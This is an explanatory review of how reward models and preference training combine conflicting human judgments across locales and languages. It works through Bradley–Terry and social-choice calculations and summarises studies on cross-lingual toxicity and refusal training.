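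Community Alignment is still a weak source of evidence on toxicity. The team excluded hate speech, politics and some other subjects from its preset prompts, though annotators could also write their own. As in D3CODE, annotators had to know some English because the instructions were in English.

### Age differences and missing safety judgments

The annotators in Community Alignment also differ in age between countries. About 74% of the Indians were between 18 and 34, compared with 42% of the Americans. The team offers subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but it matched each one to its own country's population, so the figures are still 67% and 40%.

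Age can affect preferences considerably. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports the HUMAINE study, in which 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compared 28 chatbots. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for political affiliation. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

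HUMAINE covers only two English-speaking countries, so it can't show whether age matters more than country or language. But it gives a reason to distrust a simple comparison of Indian and American choices in Community Alignment, because that would partly compare younger people with older people.

Participants in HUMAINE also judged which chatbot was better on trust, ethics and safety. They called 65% of these comparisons a tie, compared with 10% when they judged which chatbot was better overall. Petrova and colleagues think that conversations on topics people choose themselves seldom bring out these qualities, although the chatbots may also have been about equally safe. Either way, developers who want to learn what people in different countries find toxic need prompts that raise the issue, because collecting more everyday conversations would be inefficient.

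### Native speakers, translations and machine judges

Nobody seems to have counted how much multilingual preference data comes from native speakers. *IndoPref* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) states that most multilingual datasets derive from English translations, and presents an Indonesian dataset built from text that people wrote in Indonesian. Zhang, Milli and colleagues knew of only one openly available multilingual dataset of human preferences besides their own, OpenAssistant, which is mostly in English and Spanish.

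*mR3* (2025), which describes a multilingual reward model, uses about 140,000 Chatbot Arena votes in 126 languages. English accounts for 52% of them, followed by Polish (10%), Russian (7%) and Chinese (5%). Far more people speak Chinese than Polish, so these shares reflect who visits the website. *mR3* also uses HelpSteer3, which has about 40,000 human choices in 13 languages, although only one of its four parts is specifically multilingual. *MENLO* (2025), a project at Meta, collected 6,423 human-annotated pairs in 47 language varieties, an average of about 137 per variety, to study whether answers sound native.

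Community Alignment and the Chatbot Arena votes together contain at least 200,000 human choices in languages other than English, roughly 154,000 in the former and 67,000 in the latter. Most of those in Community Alignment are in four languages. The Community Alignment team checked that its French, Italian, Brazilian and American annotators were native speakers, but Chatbot Arena's voters are anonymous.

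Other projects use substitutes for native speakers' choices. *CAPO* (2025) cites four earlier efforts to create multilingual preference data and reports that none released the data. It instead pairs machine translations with human-corrected versions and treats the corrected version as preferred. This is a sensible way to teach accuracy and fluency, but the pairs contain no judgment about offense, because both versions are supposed to mean the same thing.

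Translation also affects how developers test reward models. *CroCo* (2026) checks its reward model and its judges on M-RewardBench, which translates English prompts and answers into 23 other languages and tests whether a model picks the better answer. If Korean speakers would have chosen differently from the people who labeled the English pair, a reward model that correctly predicted their choice would lose points. A high score is therefore good evidence that a reward model can process Korean, but not that it predicts Korean speakers' preferences.

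It is harder to establish how much of the data comes from machine judges. Kirk and colleagues note that the cost of human feedback encourages developers to simulate people with language models. In *MENLO*, language-model judges did worse than human annotators, and some discrepancies remained after the team trained the models for the task.

Projects that collect preferences from people in many countries often require participants to know English. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries to review how its models behave on sensitive questions, but only people who could read English were eligible. The Aya red-teaming data are more relevant to toxicity. They contain prompts in eight languages that people consider harmful either everywhere or only in particular cultures, but prompts alone don't show which of two answers a native speaker would prefer.

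## What a single reward does with disagreement, in theory

A simple hand calculation shows how pooling many people's choices into one reward affects a locale that disagrees with the rest.

### From votes to a gap between two scores

The Bradley–Terry model works with the gap between two scores. If g is answer A's score minus answer B's score, the model's probability that an annotator prefers A is

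P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−g</sup>)

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of +1 gives 73% and a gap of −1 gives 27%.

Training adjusts the scores to minimize a total called the *loss*. Each recorded choice adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the chosen answer. A choice with a predicted probability of 90% adds about 0.11, while one with 10% adds about 2.30, so confident wrong predictions add the most.

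Suppose a share p of the annotators prefer A. The average loss per choice is then

L = −p ln(P) − (1 − p) ln(1 − P)

As the gap g grows, the loss L changes at a rate of P − p, so it falls while P is below p and rises once P is above p. The loss is smallest where P equals p, which gives g = ln(p / (1 − p)). The fitted reward therefore reproduces A's share of the votes, regardless of who cast them.

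*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats reward learning as a kind of voting. It explains that the usual method assumes that annotators are interchangeable and that their conflicting choices are noisy readings of one shared judgment. On that assumption, a 48% share means A and B are almost equally good, but two groups with firm and opposite views could produce the same share.

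### One pair of answers in three locales

Suppose annotators in three invented locales compare the same two retorts, A ("Vete a fregar a otra parte") and B (the longer, polite request). Locale 1 supplies 70% of the annotators. Many people there find A sexist, and 30% of its annotators prefer A. Locales 2 and 3 supply 20% and 10% of the annotators, and 90% of the annotators in each prefer A.

The pooled share for A is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.48. The reward gap is ln(0.48 / 0.52), or −0.08, so B gets a slightly higher reward.

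If the developers gave the three locales equal weight, the share would be (0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.70 and the gap would be +0.85, so A would clearly win even though nobody had changed their mind. The tie occurs when locale 1 supplies two-thirds of the annotators, so recruiting 66% of them there instead of 70% would also make A the winner.

The developers could also fit a separate reward for each locale and average the gaps, which are −0.85 in locale 1 and +2.20 in each of the other two. With the original 70%, 20% and 10% weights, the average is +0.07, so A wins, although B won when the same people's votes were pooled. The two methods give different results because the logarithm makes the gap grow faster than the vote share as votes become more lopsided. A 90% share is twice as far from 50% as a 30% share is, but its gap is about 2.6 times as large.

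Which method is better depends on what a 90% share means. If everyone in locale 2 prefers A to B and only sometimes chooses B by mistake, a large gap indicates a strong preference, and averaging gaps takes that strength into account. If 90% of people there always choose A and 10% always choose B, the share shows how many people prefer A but not how strongly. Halpern and colleagues show that vote shares alone can't distinguish such populations, even with unlimited data. Asking each person for more than one comparison can help under some conditions. How much weight each locale should have is a moral question that more data would not settle.

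### How training enlarges a narrow win

The next step of training can make even a gap as small as −0.08 matter. When developers train the language model against the reward, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ.

Suppose the starting model writes only A or B, and writes A with probability s. Training then looks for the new probability t that makes this quantity as large as possible:

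t × g − β × [t ln(t / s) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t) / (1 − s))]

The best value of t satisfies

t / (1 − t) = s / (1 − s) × e<sup>g/β</sup>

So the odds of A after training are its starting odds multiplied by e<sup>g/β</sup>. If the starting odds are equal and β is 1, the model writes A 48% of the time, which matches the vote. If β is 0.1, the gap is multiplied by ten, so the odds become e<sup>−0.80</sup>, or about 0.45, and the model writes A about 31% of the time. The table compares the three ways of combining the judgments, with equal starting odds and β at 0.1.

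| Method | Reward gap | Preferred answer | How often the trained model writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all votes | −0.08 | B | 31% |
| Pool votes with equal weight for each locale | +0.85 | A | over 99.9% |
| Average the locales' gaps with the original weights | +0.07 | A | 66% |

With no penalty, the model would always produce the answer that most people prefer, even if the majority were only 51%, as in an example from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They call it *preference collapse* when training virtually eliminates a minority's preferred answer.

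The penalty preserves the starting model's tendencies, whether or not they match the minority's preference. If the starting model wrote A nine times as often as B, the trained model would still write A about 80% of the time, even though most annotators preferred B. Xiao, Li and colleagues compared random pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting models usually gave almost all of the probability to one answer in a pair, while the reward models' preferences were much more evenly spread. When that happens, the starting model's tendencies can easily outweigh a narrow majority's preference. By the team's own measure, a different penalty it designed brought the trained models 29% and 41% closer to the reward models' preferences.

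The formula describes the end point of perfect training, but developers often stop earlier, which limits the effect. Real reward models also reproduce vote shares less exactly than the Bradley–Terry calculation suggests, because they have to estimate each score from the text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on every individual vote. For pairs in MultiPref that most annotators had called a tie, the model still assigned an average probability of 58% to the answer it scored higher. With equal starting odds and β at 0.1, a 58% preference would lead the language model to write that answer 96% of the time. Training can therefore amplify a reward model's errors as well as real majorities.

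### When the prompt reveals the locale

A single reward model can apply more than one standard because it scores an answer together with the prompt, and the prompt's language may indicate where the user lives. If each of the three locales had its own language and its annotators judged equivalent answers in that language, the model could learn a gap of −0.85 for prompts in locale 1's language and +2.20 for prompts in the other two. Recruiting most of the annotators in locale 1 would then leave less data for the other languages, but it would no longer determine which answer scores higher in them.

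Separating the languages still leaves conflict among people who share one. Suppose locales 1 and 2 both use Spanish, while locale 3 uses another language. Among the Spanish-speaking annotators, the share that prefers A is (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) / 0.9, or 43%, and the gap is −0.27. With equal starting odds and β at 0.1, the model would write A for only about 6% of Spanish prompts, compared with 31% when all three locales were pooled. The separation gives people in locale 3 the output they prefer but makes people in locale 2 worse off, because the annotators in locale 3 who agreed with them no longer influence the output for Spanish prompts.

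Regional vocabulary, spelling or place names can sometimes reveal the locale within a language, but a short request may contain none of these. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects annotators' choices but is not part of the reward model's input. The annotator's country is hidden context whenever the prompt gives no sign of it. If developers combine datasets with different guidelines, the instructions each annotator followed are also hidden context.

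It is also hard to tell whether a reward model has learned local norms. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports average scores that differ by language, both from reward models and from language models used as judges. As with translated comments, shifting every score in a language by the same amount leaves the gaps between answers to the same prompt unchanged, so the shift matters only if developers apply one cutoff to all languages or compare answers in different languages.

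*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a test with 100 cultural knowledge questions in each language. The researchers kept the original prompts, translated the answers into ten languages and compared the scores. Consistency varied considerably between reward models and between prompt languages. The researchers treat consistent scores as the goal, which makes sense for factual answers. But if an insult scores lower in one language, the difference could be an error or could reflect how people in that locale hear the words. Only their judgments could show which.

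### How other answers change the result

When one pool of annotators compares two answers, the reward follows the majority, but with three or more answers it may not. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training with hidden context ranks answers by their *Borda count*. In an election, a candidate's Borda count goes up for every rival a voter ranks lower. Here, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another answer in the set.

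The reason is similar to the one for two answers. Halpern and colleagues show that when the loss is at its minimum, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer with the highest actual average win rate gets the highest score.

Suppose the pool also contains answer C, a much harsher insult. The 48% who prefer A like short, pointed replies, so they rank A first, C second and the long, polite B last. The 52% who prefer B dislike rudeness, so they rank B first, A second and C last. The averages are:

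- **Answer A** beats B in 48% of comparisons and C in 100%, for an average of 74%.
- **Answer B** beats A in 52% and C in 52%, for an average of 52%.
- **Answer C** beats A in 0% and B in 48%, for an average of 24%.

The reward now ranks A above B. Fitting the three scores to these votes gives a gap of about +0.67 between A and B, so the model predicts that 66% of people prefer A to B, when only 48% do. Adding the harsher insult turned A into a compromise that nobody ranks last. Developers who add very offensive answers to a dataset could therefore raise the score of a mildly offensive one, even if people's opinion of it hasn't changed.

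*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Three people rank blue first, but red wins the Borda count by seven points to six because everybody ranks it first or second. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. The Borda count tends to favor answers that most people can accept over divisive ones, which may be desirable when the choice is between insults, though critics object that it rewards blandness.

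How developers prepare the data can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair. Training then approximates the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Under that rule B comes first, because it beats both A and C by 52% to 48%. A 52% majority counts as much as a 99% majority. When developers train on the individual votes instead, near-duplicate answers can affect the result. If a model generates several versions of the same reply, the other answers are compared with it more often, which changes their average win rates.

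Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may have a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose the 52% who want B pretend to prefer the harsh insult C to A. A's average falls to 48%, C's rises to 50%, and B wins with 52%. Annotators rarely know enough about the other answers or each other's votes to plan this, but an organized group could try.

### Strong preferences and rare ones

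The Borda count also gives limited weight to how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is financial aid for low-income Americans. Training on this reward would make the chatbot mention the grant less often, which spares the majority a small inconvenience but deprives poorer students of information they badly need. The same could happen with a slur that mildly amuses most annotators but seriously hurts the few it targets.

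The team proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons with hidden context. The Bradley–Terry reward does recover it if people's opinions of each answer vary around that answer's average independently and in the same way for every answer, and the variation meets some mild conditions. Opinions seem unlikely to vary in the same way for a slur and a bland refusal, because people probably differ much more about the slur.

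Giving more weight to strong feelings also has risks, because a small group outraged by any criticism of a ruler or a religion could outweigh many people who mildly prefer an open answer. The theorem establishes which rule the reward follows but doesn't show whether that rule is fair.

It also assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a small penalty to prevent infinite scores, and complete freedom to give each answer any score. Real datasets contain only some of the possible pairs, and in practice the score of one answer affects the scores of similar ones.

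### When the reward contradicts a unanimous vote

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied what happens without that freedom. They tested rewards against *axioms*, conditions that any reasonable way of combining votes might be expected to satisfy. Two are central:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the reward must give it the higher score.
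- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority's choices in every pair fit together into a single ranking, and the reward is able to express that ranking, it must produce it.

In the example with the harsh insult, the reward violates pairwise majority consistency. Majorities prefer B to A, A to C, and B to C, so their choices form the ranking B, A, C, but the reward ranks A first. The reward does satisfy Pareto optimality, since everyone prefers A to C and A scores higher. Bradley–Terry rewards always satisfy Pareto optimality when each answer's score can take any value and annotators compare every pair equally often.

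Ge and colleagues proved that this guarantee does not hold for *linear* rewards, which multiply each of an answer's features by a fixed weight and add up the results. For Bradley–Terry and a broad family of similar losses, there are sets of answers and annotators for which the best-fitting linear reward violates both axioms. It can score one answer below another even though every annotator prefers the first. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof but noted that correcting it establishes the result.

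A small example adapted from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, shows how this can happen. Suppose a single annotator judges answers by two features, helpfulness with a weight of 0.5 and politeness with a weight of 1. There are three answers:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Politeness | Annotator's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | about 1.00 |
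| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | about −0.09 |

The annotator prefers F to E because F is slightly more polite. But D is far more helpful than both, so two of the three comparisons depend mainly on helpfulness. If the squares of the reward's weights must add up to 1, the best fit puts almost all of the weight on helpfulness. This separates D more clearly from E and F, but it ranks E above F, contrary to the annotator's preference.

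With several annotators, the weights need no explicit limit because disagreement limits them: a very large gap between the rewards of two answers incurs a large loss whenever an annotator prefers the lower-scored one. Common comparisons and large differences then influence the weights most, and the reward can rank answers in the wrong order on a small difference that all annotators agree about. In a toxicity reward, for example, a local slur might appear in few of the pairs. The reward might then score an answer containing the slur higher for its length or detail, even if everyone who compared the two answers preferred the one without it.

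A more flexible reward can still violate Pareto optimality. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable limits on their size. They also proved that linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality in an idealized dataset where the differences between answers have the same length and are spread evenly over all directions, although majority consistency can still fail there. Their result suggests that developers should control which pairs annotators compare, as well as how many people they recruit in each locale.

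These theorems show that violations can occur, but not how often. Ge and colleagues emphasize that their results are theoretical. Linear rewards also treat the features as fixed, while developers often train them too, and complete agreement is rare in a large group. But Nasipuri and colleagues found violations in real preference data with labels from individual annotators. Their own linear method had 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry reward, counting those of unanimous and majority choices together.

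*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) discusses how differences between elections and reward learning affect what theorems from voting theory mean for reward models. Voters in an election usually choose among a known list of candidates. A reward model must score answers that no annotator has seen, for users whom nobody consulted, and its scores affect those users only through the language model that developers train with them.

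Other results are more favorable. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, show that RLHF respects majority choices under assumptions they regard as mild and plausible. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that the trained model can be nearly as useful to people on average as the best possible model if the answers in the training data resemble those the starting model writes. The loss is moderate unless the two sets of answers differ greatly. In the example with three locales, however, a model that always wrote B would give 52% of all annotators the answer they preferred, but only 10% of those in locales 2 and 3.

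## Training experiments with one standard for all languages

Developers seldom have preference data from every locale, so they usually train on judgments from one source, often in English, and rely on the effect of training carrying over to other languages. In most experiments much of it does, but few of those experiments asked people in other countries whether they agreed with the result.

### English preference pairs and toxicity in 17 languages

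Many of these experiments use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. An answer's implicit reward is a number β multiplied by the logarithm of how many times as likely the trained model is to write it as the starting model was. The gap between the two answers' rewards goes into the Bradley–Terry formula as usual. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The gap is 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or about 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that annotators would choose the preferred answer. Because they did choose it, training keeps widening the gap.

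Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used this method with 24,576 English pairs, each a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then gave the models toxic prompts from RTP-LX in 17 languages and generated 25 short continuations of each. The table shows how often Perspective classified at least one of the 25 as toxic.

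| Model | Parameters | Before training | After training on English pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 1.3 billion | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM | 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM | 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 | 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues adjusted under 2% of the parameters in these models, but all of the parameters in the two smallest. The text also became less fluent, and the larger models' continuations became less varied.

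To explain the transfer, the team identified 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons as sources of toxic output. Some of these neurons promote related words in several languages, such as sexual terms in English, Spanish and Russian. Turning the 36 neurons down by hand cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, and training on English pairs made them less active in every language. Transfer was weakest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least text in mGPT's original training data. Toxicity fell more in languages where the model was better at matching toxic sentences to their English translations (a correlation of 0.73).

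This is good evidence that the model represents some insults in a form shared across many languages. But the team found the neurons with a detector trained on Jigsaw's English comments and measured the results with Jigsaw's Perspective, which matches raters from some regions better than others. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyze how much culture-specific toxicity fell. If Perspective gave *fregar* a low score, a continuation containing it would count as a success.

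Later work on refusals also found that transfer depends on what languages share inside the model. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), languages that shared more of the model's internal safety pathways with well-resourced languages were safer to begin with, and they lost more safety when the researchers blocked those pathways. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that, within a language, models represent literal translations and culturally localized prompts similarly, but that both connect only weakly to the representations of harm learned from English. This evidence is correlational, but if transfer does depend on how closely a model links a language to English, it may reflect the model's training text more than the norms of the language's speakers.

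### English reward models in other languages

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, tested whether separate reward models transfer across languages too. They assembled about 86,000 English preference pairs and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. From each of two small language models, they trained one reward model on the English pairs and one on each translation, then tested both kinds in those four languages.

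The English reward models were more accurate in every language, by an average of 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points. The test has a separate safety category, which is the closest to toxicity.

| Test language | Llama, trained on translations | Llama, trained on English | Qwen, trained on translations | Qwen, trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.8% | 88.3% |
| Italian | 88.5% | 88.7% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
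| Korean | 80.9% | 84.3% | 80.9% | 85.4% |
| Chinese | 81.2% | 82.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% |

The gains on safety were modest. Most of the average advantage came from reasoning tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the English-trained Llama gained 26.7 points in Chinese. On a set of ordinary Chinese chat questions, the English reward models were 14.0 and 11.1 points less accurate.

Hong and colleagues also used the reward models to train a larger Qwen model. The model generated four answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair for DPO. According to a language-model judge, the English rewards produced better models than the target-language rewards in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and equally good ones in Chinese.

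The labels in both training and the test came from the English data, and no Korean speaker had chosen between the Korean answers. The experiment therefore compares original text with machine-translated text under one set of judgments, and its test has the same limitation as M-RewardBench.

Transfer also works poorly in some languages, even by this standard. *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on high-resource languages were often unreliable in Indian languages with little web text. Reward models have improved since then. *CroCo* reports that a newer one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, outperformed the original baselines on M-RewardBench.

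### Global and local harm

Developers need examples of local harms to train models against them. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write prompts that might lead a chatbot to produce harmful content. The Aya red-teaming dataset contains 7,419 of these prompts in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Russian, Serbian and Filipino. The writers marked each prompt as a *global harm*, which people recognize almost everywhere, or a *local harm*, which people need knowledge of a culture or its history to recognize. Local harms made up 34% of the dataset, from 19% of the Arabic prompts to 49% of the Filipino ones.

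The local label covers both prompts that require local knowledge and prompts where the rules differ between countries. One Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. A reader has to know that the Badjao are an Indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has left out, but can then apply an ordinary rule against discrimination. The guidelines also classed a question about the best way to consume marijuana as local, because many countries allow it. A single standard could handle the Badjao prompt if the model knew enough about the Philippines, but it would give the wrong answer about marijuana in some countries. Most of the local examples printed in the paper resemble the Badjao prompt. According to the guidelines, many submissions had the wrong label, so the 34% is approximate.

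For training, the team took 50 global and 50 local prompts per language and had a language model write variations of them. Two models answered each variation, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. The resulting answer pairs made up about 15% of the training data, and the rest were general-purpose pairs. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 model in six of the languages, leaving out Serbian and Filipino.

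GPT-4 then judged the model's answers to the human-written prompts. Before training, it labeled about 36% of answers to global prompts and 26% of answers to local ones as harmful. The table shows the percentage it labeled harmful after fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the preferred answers, and after fine-tuning followed by DPO.

| Safety prompts used in training | Fine-tuning, global harm | Fine-tuning, local harm | With DPO, global harm | With DPO, local harm |
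|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global only | 12.7% | 11.4% | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| Local only | 11.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Both | 12.6% | 10.5% | 12.9% | 10.6% |

Training only on global prompts reduced local harm almost as much as training on both types. With DPO, training only on local prompts reduced both types of harm the most. Aakanksha and colleagues take this as a sign that learning about one type of harm helps a model with the other. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why adding global prompts left more global harm than training on local prompts alone. The advantage of local prompts alone was much smaller without DPO, and the figures have no error margins, so it may be due to chance in a single training run.

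Harmful answers fell in all six languages after DPO, by 79% in Arabic and 72% in Hindi but by only 32% in French, where local harm rose. The team could not explain the rise. Part of the difficulty may be deciding what counts as harm. The paper's example of a local harm in French is a request for ideas to expose the incompetence of the French police and reduce their funding, which many people would consider ordinary politics. Judges could therefore disagree about whether a helpful reply is harmful.

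### GPT-4's labels compared with native speakers'

GPT-4 both chose the preferred answers for training and judged the results. To check its judgments, the team sampled 100 prompts and had native speakers of the six languages label the models' answers.

| Model | Harmful according to GPT-4 | Harmful according to native speakers | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
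| DPO without fine-tuning | 22.3% | 38.3% | 75.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% | 79.7% |
| Fine-tuning only | 11.2% | 25.6% | 81.8% |

Aakanksha and colleagues call this a high level of agreement, but it is more modest when corrected for chance, with kappas of roughly 0.37 to 0.44. GPT-4 and the native speakers ranked the four models in the same order, so GPT-4 was good enough to choose between training methods but not to estimate how much harm remained. For the model trained with fine-tuning and DPO, GPT-4 labeled about one answer in seven as harmful, while native speakers labeled nearly one in three as harmful.

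The gap may be partly due to the task, because GPT-4 judged whether the answer was harmful, while the native speakers judged the prompt and answer together, and the prompts were harmful by design. But the native speakers labeled far fewer pairs as harmful after training, so they evidently weighed the answers too.

GPT-4's errors were mostly omissions. If its percentages and the native speakers' describe the same answers, then before training GPT-4 missed about 52% of the answers that native speakers considered harmful, and after fine-tuning and DPO it missed about 60%. Training that mainly removed the harms GPT-4 recognizes would probably cause such an increase, but the sample is too small to establish that this happened. The published figures also combine all six languages and both global and local prompts.

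### Newer experiments in more languages

Some newer models rarely give harmful answers to the Aya prompts. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested four small chat models before any extra training and found harmful answers in only 0.5% to 2.1% of cases, though they used a different judge. Researchers have therefore turned to harder prompts and more languages.

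In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusal mechanism other developers had disabled, so that any refusals would mostly come from the new training. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer, averaged over the 12 languages.

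| DPO training data | Number of pairs | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4% | 67.9% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| All languages except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.5% | 0.5% |

Training in English alone was enough for the smaller model, but the larger one still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of Slovenian requests and 13.5% of Slovak ones. Training in all 12 languages nearly eliminated these harmful answers, but it also used 12 times as many examples, so the variety of languages may not be the only reason. English-only training worked well for the smaller model's safety, but it also made the model reply in the user's language much less often, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

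The team also trained the smaller model in one language at a time, with the same number of examples. After training in English, the model gave harmful answers to 6.2% of Latvian requests, compared with 8.1% after training in Latvian itself. After training in Latvian, it gave harmful answers to 35% of English requests. If transfer measured how similar Latvian and English norms are, it should work about equally well in both directions. The imbalance more likely reflects how well the model knows each language, or the quality of the machine-generated Latvian examples.

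Neuwinger and colleagues trained models in 44 languages and tested them in 60. They replaced the dangerous words in harmful English prompts with labeled blanks and translated the rest. A language model then filled the blanks with generic terms or with local groups, organizations and events. Filling the same blanks with harmless words produced benign prompts, which show whether a model has learned to refuse everything.

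Training reduced harmful answers from 21.5% to 2.9% in the chat model Olmo-3-7B and from 10.3% to 1.4% in another, Apertus-8B. The gains were nearly as large in languages absent from the training data. But after training, Olmo refused more benign prompts (19.8%, up from 2.7%), while Apertus refused fewer.

Results in English predicted little about results in the other languages. In one test, a larger Olmo model gave no harmful answers to the original English prompts but gave harmful answers to 13.7% of the translations. Llama-3.3-70B showed the opposite pattern, with harmful answers to 13.0% of the English prompts and 5.3% of the translations. When prompts were otherwise worded the same, versions with local names and with generic terms elicited harmful answers about equally often. However, fewer than half of the requests that elicited a harmful answer in either version did so in both.

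However, every localized prompt keeps the harm label of the English original. The dataset can therefore test whether a model recognizes a familiar harm when it involves a local group, but it cannot include harms that only local people would recognize. Human reviewers agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones, so some of the refusals counted as mistakes may have been justified.

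### Who gives the feedback and how developers combine it

A single standard also depends on whose ratings developers use and what they do when raters disagree. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people, nearly all living in the United States or Germany, to rate 1,761 chatbot answers to prompts related to gender. Participants rated toxicity and four other qualities on five-point scales, and the German participants read translations. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed about 85% of the time.

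Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on toxicity or any of the other qualities. Men gave lower toxicity ratings than women. The paper describes the difference as 18% less toxic, but that figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82, which means that if half of the women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of the men would.

The team then trained seven models with DPO on different versions of the toxicity ratings, and GPT-4o-mini scored the new answers from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic).

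| Version of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Every rating, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| Every rating, reduced to yes or no | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Most common rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The five annotators in the earlier example rated the *fregar* reply 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5. The most common rating is 1, while the average rounds to 3. Training on every rating keeps both the 1s and the 5.

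Unanimous ratings probably did worst because there were so few of them, about 260 if raters disagreed on 85% of the answers. Keeping every rating also gives about three times as many labels as keeping only the most common one. But the number of labels can't explain why averages did nearly as well as the full set, since averaging, like keeping the most common rating, gives one label per answer. Averages preserve some information about the minority's ratings, which a majority vote discards. The yes-or-no version is also an imperfect test, because the team created it by dropping neutral ratings instead of asking people a yes-or-no question.

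The choice of training method mattered even more. Ali and colleagues also tried a method that converts each rating directly into a reward, from 0 if the annotator strongly agrees that an answer is toxic to 1 if they strongly disagree. When they trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, this method lowered toxicity by only 0.020, compared with 0.159 for DPO.

By comparison, the choice of raters had a small effect. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Answers from models trained on liberals' feedback scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness than answers from models trained on conservatives' feedback, and the gap between White and Black participants' feedback was similar. These gaps could be real improvements, or GPT-4o-mini's scoring could favor what liberals and White participants consider emotionally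 aware. Two experts agreed with 85% of its scores on 50 answers, but that test is too small to tell which explanation is right. The team did not train separate models on American and German ratings, so the experiment can't show whether the raters' country matters.

### When one evaluator scores every language

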